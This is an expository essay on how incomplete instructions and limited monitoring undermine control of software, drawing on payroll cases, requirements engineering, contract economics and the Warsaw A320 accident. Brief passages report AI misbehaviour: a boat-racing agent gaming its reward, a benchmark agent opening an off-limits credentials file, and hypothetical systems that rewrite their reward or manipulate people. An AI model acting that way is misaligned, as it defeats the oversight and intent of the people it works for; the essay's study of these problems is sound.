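# Incomplete specification of complex software and the limits of monitoring it

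## What specifying, instructing and monitoring software mean

People control software mostly by telling it what to do and by watching what it does so they can step in when something goes wrong. The directions may be a contract with a supplier, a formal specification, or a plain sentence typed to an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps). Directions rarely cover every case the software will encounter, and the people watching see only part of what happens. Economists, software engineers, human-factors researchers and AI researchers have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names, so the terms need defining first.

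### From intent to behaviour

A person's intent for a piece of software goes through several forms before it has any effect. The intent is what the person wants, including the parts they have not said or thought of. They put some of it into an instruction, a request in ordinary language. A person or a program turns the instruction into a specification, a statement of what the software must do at its inputs and outputs. A programmer, or a model that writes code, turns the specification into a program, which then runs and affects the world. Some projects skip a step. For example, often nobody writes a specification for an AI agent's work.

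Something can go missing at each step. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from near the start: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." One user wants to keep a single copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another wants every repeated number removed, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would probably ask which reading was meant, or would know from the project which one made sense. A language model typically writes code for the first reading, which runs without an error but is the wrong program for the second user. Researchers call an instruction like this underspecified, meaning that it permits several behaviours and the user wants only some of them.

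A program that doesn't meet its specification has an ordinary bug. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a less familiar kind of failure, in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the result is still not what anyone intended.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

For Jackson, a requirement is a condition that someone wants to be true in the world, and the customer can state it without mentioning a computer. People waiting for a lift, for example, want it to come to their floor and stop there. The lift's controller cannot directly control the car's position. It can switch a motor on and off and read some sensors, so the specification can mention only those. It can require the controller to switch the motor off when the sensor at the requested floor comes on.

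Facts about the lift connect the specification to the requirement. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it ends up a quarter of an inch low. Jackson calls statements of such facts environment assertions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which takes its definitions from his work with Pamela Zave, also uses the term "domain assumption" for a claim about the world that must be true if software meeting its specification is to satisfy the requirement.

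If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches, the controller still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor. Checking the controller against its specification would reveal no error, because the false statement is about the brake.

Domain assumptions are hard to get right, even with care. Engineers have built computers so that there is no doubt whether someone pressed a particular key, but nobody has made the rest of the world that unambiguous. Jackson notes that "payment" means different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. He adds that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

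### Principals, agents and monitors

Economists call the party for whom a task is done the principal, and the party that does it the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates Jensen and Meckling's standard 1976 definition, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision authority to the agent. The decision authority is the part that matters for software. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who tells an agent to "fix a piece of code" also gives the agent considerable discretion about how to fix it.

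The rest of the economic model fits software less well. Economists treat a human agent as someone with their own interests, who needs an incentive to put the principal's first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that an AI agent in principle gets its goal from its designer, but they think a conflict still arises whenever the stated goal differs from the intended one. For simpler software, the argument doesn't require such a conflict. A payroll program has no interests, but it can still do the wrong thing because its instructions are incomplete.

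A monitor is a person who watches a system and may approve, correct or stop it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, and describes how growing automation moves people from operating a system to supervising it. Monitors rarely check everything, so *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines delegation as involving a principal, an agent, a set of tasks the agent may perform, and a "corrector" who reviews a subset of the results. It also distinguishes the success rate of the agent's raw output from the success rate after correction. For example, if an agent gets five payments in every hundred wrong and a clerk fixes them all, the corrected record shows no errors, but the agent's own success rate is still 95%.

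The monitor's judgment also has two parts, completion (finishing the task) and compliance (keeping within its constraints). *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately across 48 computer tasks. In one, an agent has to set the access permissions on a directory. If it sets them correctly but opens an off-limits credentials file along the way, it has completed the task but failed on compliance. An agent that stops to ask a necessary question has complied without completing the task. *AM-Bench* applies the same constraints even in versions of a task that don't mention them, so its compliance score measures agreement with the intent, which can be stricter than the instruction. It is less clear whether an agent that breaks an unstated rule has disobeyed anyone.

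### Two senses of "contract"

In law and economics, the ideal contract is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement between parties that specifies what is to be done, and for what reward, in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete for reasons that include the cost of drafting and events nobody imagined. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the seemingly complete promise makes no exception for either.

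In programming, a contract states what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains this with the example of a courier in Paris. The client provides a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. In code, the client's obligations correspond to the precondition, which must hold when another part of the program calls the code. The courier's obligation corresponds to the postcondition, which the called code guarantees in return. If the precondition does not hold, the bug is in the calling code, and the called code has no obligation to do anything, just as the courier owes nothing on a 6-kilogram parcel. If the precondition holds but the postcondition does not, the bug is in the called code.

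The parties to the pea contract may discover a gap in it only when the hurricane arrives, and the law or the custom of the trade can then fill it. A precondition, by contrast, deliberately limits what the code promises. If the precondition isn't met, the code has no duties, but the computer will still do something, and no court decides what that should be. Meyer recognizes that the relevant laws and common business practice belong to every contract of a certain kind, even if nobody repeats them. Their counterpart in his method is the class invariant, a condition that binds a whole family of routines, but a programmer has to write it down.

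### "Pay everyone on the 25th"

Suppose an office in Britain that pays monthly salaries tells its payroll program to "pay everyone on the 25th". This instruction is enough for most people in most months.

An instruction to pay employees on the 25th of each month fails every December, because the 25th is a bank holiday. In 2026 it falls on a Friday and the following Monday is also a bank holiday, so the nearest banking days are Thursday the 24th and Tuesday the 29th. Either is a normal choice. *Reporting payroll when your normal payday falls on a non-banking day* (2019), guidance from the CIPP, the payroll profession's institute, covers both early and late payment. An employee whose rent is due on the 28th would care which day the program picks. Weekends cause the same problem in about two months out of seven. "Pay" might also mean either that the money leaves the office's account on the 25th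 or that it reaches the employee's account that day.

Suppose an employee on £3,000 a month left on 10 September 2026. If "everyone" means everyone on the books when the month began, she gets £3,000. If she is paid for the share of calendar days before she left, she gets 10/30 of her salary, or £1,000. If the share is based on working days, she gets 8/22, or about £1,091. None of these figures includes pay for holiday she has earned but not taken, and the sentence does not specify whether she has to wait until the 25th to be paid.

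A third employee claims twelve hours of overtime, and his manager agrees to eight. The program could pay twelve, or eight, or no overtime until they settle it. It could also hold back his whole salary, which nobody wants but the sentence does not exclude. The British government's page on *Sending an FPS after payday* has a rule for how to report the payment to the tax authority when overtime comes to light late, but that rule does not help decide who is right about the four hours.

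After each run, the program gives the office a payment report that lists the name, amount and date for every payment. The report shows that December's wages went out on the 24th. It also shows £3,000 next to the name of the woman who left, but a reader will only recognise this if they know she left. The report doesn't flag employees who are missing from it, but the office can find them by comparing it with the staff list. The report doesn't show the disputed overtime, because it gives one total per person, and it doesn't show whether the money arrived.

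The payment report also omits what the program sent to the tax authority, HMRC. For each payday, an employer files a Full Payment Submission, which includes a payment date. HMRC's *Running payroll* tells employers who pay early because of a bank holiday to enter the regular payday. LITRG, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, warns that a wrong date can put two monthly wages into one assessment period for Universal Credit, a benefit whose amount depends on income in each monthly period. For example, an employee's period might run from the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next. If she is paid early on 24 December and the program enters that date, her November and December wages both fall in the period ending that day, and none falls in the next. Her benefit may drop sharply even though every line of the office's payment report is correct.

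Salary dates that shift around weekends and bank holidays have caused this trouble nationally. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes how the Universal Credit computer system counted some claimants' income twice in certain months and not at all in others. Four claimants challenged the government, and the case ended in the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). According to Leigh Day (2020), solicitors for the claimants, the judges unanimously held it unlawful that the regulations did not cater for such shifts. That October, the government laid new rules that allow it to move a payment to a different assessment period (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). The gap here was in the regulations, so professional drafters had missed much the same case as the writer of the office's five-word sentence.

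### Whether the direction settles the case, and whether anyone can tell

Whether the direction settles a case is a separate question from whether anyone can tell that the program handled the case wrongly, so not all of these are failures to specify the job properly.

The woman who left on the 10th is an example of the first failing on its own. The software paid her £3,000 because the sentence did not cover her case. Anyone who knows she has left can spot the overpayment in the payment report, and the office can ask for the excess back, so the error is a minor nuisance.

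The payment date example shows the second failing without the first. Suppose the office has put HMRC's rule into the program's specification, and a bug makes the program enter 24 December anyway. The specification covered this case completely, so a longer or clearer one would not have prevented the error. The office has no sign of the error, and the first person affected is an employee whose benefit has dropped and who may not know why.

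*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws a similar distinction between a "specification gap" (the principal cannot write the objective down completely) and an "information gap" (the agent acts on sources that the principal never sees). The information gap is narrower than the question here because it concerns only what goes into the agent's decision, whereas the office in the payroll case could not see the output.

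Whether an instruction is complete and how well a monitor can see the results are separate questions, but not quite independent. Suppose the payment report lists £1,091 for the woman who left. Anyone reading the report can see the figure, but nobody can tell whether it is right until someone decides whether to count calendar days or working days. Lahiri makes the general point that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. So an incomplete instruction can leave even a monitor who sees everything unable to judge the results. A poor view of the results, however, does not make an instruction any less complete.

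Some evidence suggests that the errors people miss tend to be serious. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about different ways delegated work goes wrong, and the users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. These are ratings, not measured detection rates. Participants who had never encountered a failure but thought it plausible also rated it as less noticeable than those who had encountered it, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the pattern.

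Both questions matter for control because a person controls a system through what they tell it and through what they can see and correct. Instructions cover the cases their author foresaw. In other cases, the person has to notice the problem in time to correct it, and they have to do this from the outside. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that what the principal meant may differ from what the agent took in, and that the principal does not directly observe the agent's internal state. More checking can make up for a vague instruction, but only if the checker has the relevant facts. If the office made the program wait for a clerk's approval before every payment, the clerk could catch the disputed overtime, provided the screen listed it separately. But if the clerk saw only names, amounts and the day the money left, the wrong date would still get through, because the office could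 stop the program on 24 December but would have no reason to.

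## Why contracts leave cases open

A longer instruction would have spared the office some of its trouble. A clause about bank holidays would have covered the December case, another about leavers would have covered the September one, and the office could have kept adding clauses for as long as anyone could think of cases. That process would end in a complete contingent contract, which has a term for every possible state of the world. Economists disagree about why real contracts fall short of this. The reason matters because cheaper drafting would shrink a gap caused by lawyers' fees but not one caused by the nature of writing.

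### The usual reasons, in one software purchase

Suppose the office hires a software firm to write its payroll program for £70,000. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists have given for gaps in contracts, and nearly all of them could apply to this purchase.

Contracts leave some cases open because nobody thinks of them. An office that signed a software contract in 2019 would not have had a clause about furlough, the scheme under which the British government paid most of the wages of staff who had no work because of the pandemic. The program had no category for people who were employed, idle and partly paid by the state, and the contract did not settle who would pay to add one. Economists attribute this to bounded rationality, which here means that people can't think of everything.

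Other cases do occur to the parties but aren't worth the trouble of specifying. The lawyers could work out what the program should do if an employee dies between the payroll run and payday, but their fee might well be more than the cost of any dispute this prevented.

The parties may also prefer to leave out a clause that costs little to write if it would be expensive to enforce. For example, the office would like the program to be easy for a new clerk to learn, but a court would need expert witnesses from both sides to decide whether it is, and might still get it wrong.

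Some facts also can't be established in court at a reasonable cost. If delivery slips by two months, the office may have been slow to hand over its staff records, or the programmers may have been busy with another client. The people on the project know which it was, but a judge with two sets of emails may not. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Nobody can enforce a penalty that depends on it.

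A party may also stay silent about a case to get better terms. The firm may know that its program slows badly above 500 employees. If it proposes a clause about growth in staff numbers, the office will wonder why and may offer less.

In all these cases the parties would have been better off with a complete contract if they could have had one for free. But parties also leave some gaps on purpose, because a complete contract is feasible but would be worse. For example, the office doesn't yet know which reports its managers will want, but it will after six months of use. It can fix the list now on poor information, leave it open and expect to negotiate later, or let an adjudicator who will know more decide.

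### A contract as an algorithm

Cost and limited foresight explain many of the gaps in contracts, but some gaps might remain even if the parties had ample money and foresight. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, examined whether the written form itself causes gaps.

A written contract has a finite number of clauses, and someone must be able to apply them and reach an answer in a finite number of steps. If clause 4 sends the court to clause 9 and clause 9 sends it back to clause 4, the court never reaches an answer. Anderlini and Felli therefore require the contract to be an algorithm from states of the world to outcomes. A companion paper, *Describability and Agency Problems* (Anderlini and Felli, 1993), describes how the algorithm would run. Each state is a possibly infinite list of features, each either present or absent. Under the contract, the court checks some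 features, then perhaps others depending on what it finds, and then stops. Two states that differ only in a feature the court doesn't check must lead to the same payment.

Most conceivable agreements cannot be written as a finite text. In principle, every finite text could be numbered, but no numbering covers every way of assigning payments to infinite lists of features. This might seem to prove that written contracts must be incomplete.

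The algorithmic form of a contract, taken alone, loses the parties almost nothing, because they can still get very close to the terms they want. Suppose the ideal deduction for late delivery follows an irregular curve that no formula captures, but never climbs faster than £200 a day. The contract can set a single deduction for each day, equal to the ideal deduction at midday, and no deduction will be more than £100 off. With hourly bands, the maximum error falls to about £4. *Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) explains why this works generally. To know what an ideal contract is worth to them, the parties must be able to average its payoffs over all the states, and any function that can be averaged in this way can be approximated as closely as one likes by a series of steps that a finite text can express.

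Anderlini and Felli get incomplete contracts by adding another restriction, that the parties must also use an algorithm to choose the contract. With both restrictions, the best contract the parties can select has gaps. Choosing a contract may be harder than writing one because some well-defined questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop, have no algorithm that answers them correctly in every case. A good contract could therefore exist, and be short enough to write, even though no procedure reliably finds it. It is debatable whether human bargaining is an algorithm, but a specification written by another program certainly comes from one.

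The approximation result also requires payoffs to change smoothly, which is less safe to assume for software than for peas. In the payroll case, entering one date instead of the next could sharply cut an employee's benefit. That jump doesn't undermine the theory, because the parties can write "25 December" in a contract. The approximation can fail when payoffs jump at a point that a finite text cannot specify exactly. In one example in *Describability and Agency Problems*, the principal's satisfaction jumps at such a point, and the best contract that can be written does not depend on the agent's actions or their results. In another, the jump is in how actions lead to results. The parties can then get close to the ideal outcome, but only with a contract that pays for results and leaves out the agent's actions.

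Al-Najjar and colleagues wanted a case in which approximation fails altogether. They have in mind Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who declined to define hard-core pornography but said, "I know it when I see it." In their model, the parties know how likely such an event is and what it would cost them. But the event's probability stays the same given any finite description a contract could contain, so the best written contract contains no payments at all.

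To get this result, they have to give up a standard rule of probability, countable additivity. If a whole number is picked at random with every number equally likely, each number has probability zero, yet the chance of getting some number is one, so the separate chances don't add up to the total. Their model needs probabilities like these, which ordinary probability theory forbids. They prove that any model with the same result needs them too, and they accept that anyone who rejects such probabilities is more or less committed to saying that nobody can make "too complex to describe" precise. Giving up the rule is a large concession, and a reason to look elsewhere for the source of most real gaps.

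### Foreseeing the payoff without foreseeing the event

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that events the parties can't describe in advance need not matter. The parties care about an event only for what they gain or lose from it. If they can list the possible gains and losses, with probabilities, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details once they know them. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, the parties then do as well as they would if they could describe every event in advance.

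Once the program exists, the office will be tempted to lie and say that it isn't worth much. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives a procedure that removes this temptation, which is easier to follow with invented figures.

Suppose the firm spends £20,000 on research, and the finished program is worth £100,000 to the office. The office spends £10,000 tidying its records, which brings the firm's production cost down to £30,000. Both sides know the value and the cost, but a court could not verify either, and nobody could have described the program when the contract was signed. On delivery, the office announces the value and the firm announces the cost. The price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant agreed at the start. If the constant is minus £60,000, the price is £70,000 and each side gains £20,000 after its own spending.

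Now suppose the office claims that the program is worth only £60,000, which would cut the price to £30,000. The firm may challenge this claim. The office must then pay the firm a fine and choose between getting no program and paying nothing more, or buying the program for £80,000. An office that valued the program at £60,000 would refuse to buy it. This one values it at £100,000, so it buys the program, which shows that it lied. If the office had told the truth, the firm's challenge would have failed and the firm would have owed twice the fine. So the office doesn't gain by lying, and the firm doesn't gain by challenging a truthful claim. The price formula is designed so that an extra pound of value raises the firm's price by a pound, which leads the firm to do the right amount of research. Any saving in production cost comes off the price, so the office has a reason to tidy its records.

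Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), reply that the parties can always renegotiate. The double fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because if the office received it, the office would have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. But just before the firm pays, both sides would do better to cancel that clause and split the money. If they can't commit not to do this, the threat of the fine isn't credible, and in a sufficiently complex setting a procedure like Maskin's achieves no more than having no contract.

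Maskin proposes replacing the double fine with a gamble in which the firm has an even chance of paying the office a large sum or receiving the same sum from it. On average the office gains nothing, so it has no reason to sabotage a justified challenge, but a firm that dislikes risk will want to avoid the gamble. He suggests that the office register its choice by pressing one of two computer keys, so that the draw happens before anyone can renegotiate. The scheme depends on the parties being averse to risk.

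The theorem also requires, roughly, that the ideal contract treat two states alike whenever the parties' preferences in them are alike. This condition matters for hired work because, as Maskin and Tirole point out, the standard principal-agent model breaks it. In that model, a good result is evidence that the agent worked hard, so the ideal contract pays more for it, even if the principal's attitude to money is the same whether the result is good or bad. They add that most models of incomplete contracts satisfy the condition.

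The assumption of foresight is the hardest to accept. An office that never thought of furlough could hardly have put a probability on what it would cost. Tirole (1999) sees a tension throughout the literature between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that describing things is costly for them. Maskin grants that real people may not be able to forecast their payoffs so well, and he doesn't claim that anyone signs contracts like his. The Japanese publisher Yuhikaku's web supplement to a textbook makes the same observation and describes how Hart later changed course. In Hart's newer account, a seller who feels cheated by the contract price may deliberately deliver worse goods, so a simple fixed price can be better than an elaborate contingent one because it gives people less to feel cheated about.

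Maskin and Tirole have a good case that unforeseen events don't by themselves explain incomplete contracts, but they haven't shown that real parties could close the gaps. Their remedy also has no counterpart when the office is instructing a program, because the procedure depends on two parties who know what they stand to gain and who fear the fine, and a payroll program has no interests to announce or protect.

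### Whether harm defies specification

Everyone in that dispute assumes that the parties know a good outcome when they get one. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, starts from the contested meaning of "harm" and claims that no specification can ever capture it completely. If that were right, no amount of spending could close the gap.

Young's argument uses information theory. For a case chosen at random from all those a system might encounter, let O be whether the case is actually harmful, and let S be what the specification implies about whether it is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is before consulting the specification. It is zero if every case has the same answer and one bit if the cases split evenly. The mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes.

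1. There is a ground truth about harm, and it is external to the specification.
2. Because it is external, it contains information that the specification lacks.
3. A complete specification would determine the ground truth fully, so I(O;S) would equal H(O).
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so I(O;S) is always less than H(O), and every specification of harm is incomplete.

Step 3 is sound. By definition, I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S), where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the specification implies. The specification is complete exactly when H(O|S) is zero. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which claims that some uncertainty must remain. The only support for step 2 is that the truth about harm comes from outside, but a specification can fully capture an external truth. For example, the government decides which days are bank holidays in England, and a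 payroll program has no influence on that decision. In 2026, eight of the 365 days are bank holidays, which gives an entropy of about 0.15 bits. A program with the eight dates in a table classifies every day correctly, so the mutual information is also about 0.15 bits and the specification is complete.

A later version, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero. It also appeals to the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. That rule only establishes that I(O;S) is at most H(O). The bank holiday table meets the new condition and is still complete.

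Unlike a list of bank holidays, harm has endless cases, so no table could hold them all. The approximation result shows that this alone doesn't prevent a finite text from coming very close. The more serious difference is that people disagree about the cases. In Young's example, a medical triage system told to minimise harm must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree over such cases, and gives a hypothetical set of 1,000 with an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which a system captures 0.4. Even real figures would show only that one system fell short.

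Disagreement is also a poor measure of H(O). If everyone agreed on which half of the cases were harmful, the entropy would be a full bit with no disagreement. Where people are divided over the five patients and the one, it is unclear whether there is a ground truth for the specification to miss, so the example weakens step 1. The specification needs a decision there, much as the office had to choose between calendar days and working days for the woman who left. A hospital could make that decision and write it down, though many people might think it chose wrongly.

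So the argument shows that complete specification is difficult, not that it is impossible. Young's less formal points are more convincing. Chemotherapy can be harmful to one patient and right for another, and a biased algorithm may be in use for years before anyone discovers the bias. These are examples of the economists' unforeseen and hard-to-describe contingencies, in a field where people also disagree about the aim. Young is also more careful in places in the later version, calling the specification "likely incomplete" in one passage and leaving the measurement of disagreement about harm to future work.

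### What Indian software firms signed

How much these gaps matter to people who buy software is an empirical question. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explains that the industry suits the question because nobody knows how hard a customised program will be to write until work has begun. When a project runs late, each side can blame the other, and a court can't verify who is right.

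The parties can choose between two basic types of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm bears the cost of an overrun, and the client has little reason to restrain its demands. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked and so bears the risk. Firms prefer time and materials, but in Banerjee and Duflo's model a client agrees to it only if the firm has a reputation for controlling costs. Banerjee and Duflo therefore expected time-and-materials contracts to be more common among older firms, in repeat business and in work for a parent company.

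To test this, they ranked each contract as fixed-price, mixed or time-and-materials, and used an ordered probit (a regression for outcomes that fall in a natural order) to relate contract type to signs of the firm's reputation, controlling for project and client characteristics. They ran similar analyses of whether a project overran and how much of the overrun the firm paid for. Young firms were more likely to have fixed-price contracts and paid a larger share of overruns, while work for a parent company tended to be on time and materials. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise the finding in *What Does Reputation Buy?* by saying that a reputation for reliability can help firms get contracts under which they carry less risk of overruns.

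This evidence comes from a survey, and a firm's age is only a rough proxy for its reputation. An older firm may simply be better at estimating, and a client might trust it for that reason. Still, reputation was associated with both the contract the parties first signed and who paid after renegotiation, so even a fixed price did not always settle who paid. A fixed price, as the office's £70,000 contract would, allocates the cost of an unforeseen difficulty without describing the difficulty.

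Later work suggests that the choice is less binary. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013) argue in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* that when specifications change a lot, the parties end up with several hybrids of the two types. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, a study of 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor, cites earlier findings that offshore vendors make higher profits on average on time and materials contracts, so these contracts should not be seen purely as a reward for good behaviour.

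### How people get by with incomplete contracts

Reputation is one of several things that let people work under incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put the most emphasis on implied terms, the obligations that law and custom add to what the parties wrote. Their example is a worker who earns a set amount for each box she carries across a room. The room had no vase in it when she signed the contract, and the contract doesn't mention one. A vase later appears in her path, and she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

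Both parties can rely on this in advance. The employer knows that he will forget things and that the worker can fill them in, and the worker knows that the additions will be reasonable. She has to avoid the vase, for example, but she doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks her out. This shared expectation makes it sensible to sign an incomplete contract.

Custom gives little guidance on who should pay for a furlough module, so the parties have to renegotiate. The original contract still sets each side's bargaining position. If the firm owes nothing beyond what it has delivered, and only its programmers understand the code, it can charge a great deal for the change. Economists call this hold-up. The office may anticipate this and spend less on adapting its own work to the program, which leaves both sides worse off.

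Which party has the stronger bargaining position depends largely on residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. For physical assets these rights normally come with ownership, and in software much depends on who owns the source code. If the office owns it, the office can hire another firm to add furlough, but otherwise it must ask the supplier. A central result in this literature is that ownership should go to whichever party's unwritten decisions add more to the joint value, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace to Grossman, Hart and Moore. The supplier should therefore keep the code if the program is good mainly because the supplier keeps improving it, and the office should own it if the value comes mainly from the office's own adaptations. A party can have the right to decide without knowing enough to use it, a distinction economists draw between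 formal and real authority.

### Reward functions as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to machines. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a system with a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state. These values reflect what the designer wants only in the circumstances the designer thought about, so the reward function is like an incomplete contract, even though it gives a value for every case. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

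Their table sets the reasons for incomplete contracts beside reasons for faulty rewards. In slightly plainer words, it runs as follows.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so the system has harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe the fact, or a court can't verify it | Nobody knows how to build the reward, because the learning problem is unsolved |
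| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to complete the reward |
| The parties behave strategically | Designers withhold information from the learner on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its present reward |

The upper rows match well. A designer who never thought of the vase is in the same position as an office that never thought of furlough. The comparison in the last row is strained, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that strategic bargaining does not translate as obviously. They also concede a larger difference. A machine, unlike a human agent, gets its goal from its designer, so in principle there should be nothing to bargain over.

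In practice the stated goal can still differ from the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if this divergence is the only problem, and "strongly strategic" if the system might also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The office needs the software firm's consent to change their contract and usually has to pay for it, whereas the designer of a weakly strategic system can replace its reward function at any time. Only a strongly strategic system would need something like compensation to accept the change. The costs of renegotiation, a major concern in economics, therefore mostly disappear for ordinary software, provided that someone notices the fault.

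One lesson from economics still applies despite the difference in motives. When a principal can measure only some of an agent's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A garage that pays its mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to invent repairs. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but courtesy to other drivers is hard, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the best reward for speed may be weaker than the designer could make it.

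The machine lacks the context that surrounds a human contract. A robot rewarded for moving boxes, with no penalty for breaking things, will knock over a vase in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need outside norms like those a human worker draws on. They think building in a list of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The vase hardly matters if the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, but it matters again if the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The machine would need some way to work out what the people around it would accept.

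Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the comparison to language models. These models have an advantage over the box-moving robot because they absorb many signals about norms from their training text, but they may still fail to apply the right norm in the right place. In the paper's example, a model suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol.

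## What a formal specification, a proof and a test each establish

Custom and courts fill the gaps in human contracts, but a program can rely on neither, so software engineers have tried to leave no gaps. They write a formal specification, meaning one in mathematical notation, and check the program against it by proof or by running tests. Such a check can be very strong, but it covers only what the specification mentions, so the controller of the lift with the worn brake would have passed it.

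### The satisfaction argument

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out exactly how specifications relate to requirements in their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Write R for the requirement, S for the specification and D for the domain assumptions. The engineers have a satisfactory specification when

D, S ⊢ R

The formula D, S ⊢ R means that R follows logically from D and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Engineers also call it a satisfaction argument.

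D and S must be consistent with each other, because any statement follows from a contradiction. D must also be true, which logic cannot establish. Zave sums up the paper by saying that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

Jackson defines a specification as something that lets a programmer build the machine without knowing any more about its surroundings. This division of labour is convenient, but a programmer who doesn't need to know about brakes is unlikely to notice that an assumption about them is false.

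### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. One passenger and one of the two pilots died.

The A320 slows down on the ground mainly by using spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), thrust reversers (which direct engine exhaust forwards) and wheel brakes. Fully opening the ground spoilers or using reverse thrust in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's systems kept both locked until their sensors indicated a landing. The wheel brakes had a separate condition.

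| Device | Condition for working | Distance along the runway when it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots | 1,680 m (fully open) |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | 1,900 m (full reverse thrust) |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning fast enough, relative to a speed that the brake computer calculated | About 1,830 m |

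The runway was 2,800 metres long. Because of a warning about sudden changes in the wind, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual, and the pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The pilot found that the wheel brakes didn't work and asked his colleague to help. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left leg had not compressed far enough for the computer to register a landing, which delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. The left gear made firm contact at 1,525 metres, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers before then.

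The satisfaction argument shows where the fault lay. Take the spoilers, and suppose the crew has armed them. There are two requirements, and each depends on a different assumption:

- **R1:** the spoilers stay closed in flight.
- **R2:** the spoilers open promptly after landing.
- **S:** open the spoilers when, and only when, both shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
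- **D1:** in flight, neither of those signals occurs.
- **D2:** promptly after landing, at least one of them occurs.

Requirement R1 follows from assumption D1 and specification S, and requirement R2 follows from assumption D2 and S. At Warsaw, D1 was true, but D2 was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft used 755 metres of runway. The spoilers behaved as specified throughout. A proof that the software met S would have been correct, but it would not have stopped the aircraft from running off the end.

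D2 looks plausible because people easily treat "landed" as a plain fact. The term needs what the University of Waterloo page calls a "designation", an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the world. Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress, so the two together needed at least 12,600 kilograms, about 21% of the aircraft's weight that day. They could not both compress while the wings carried more than four fifths of the weight, even with all the wheels on the runway.

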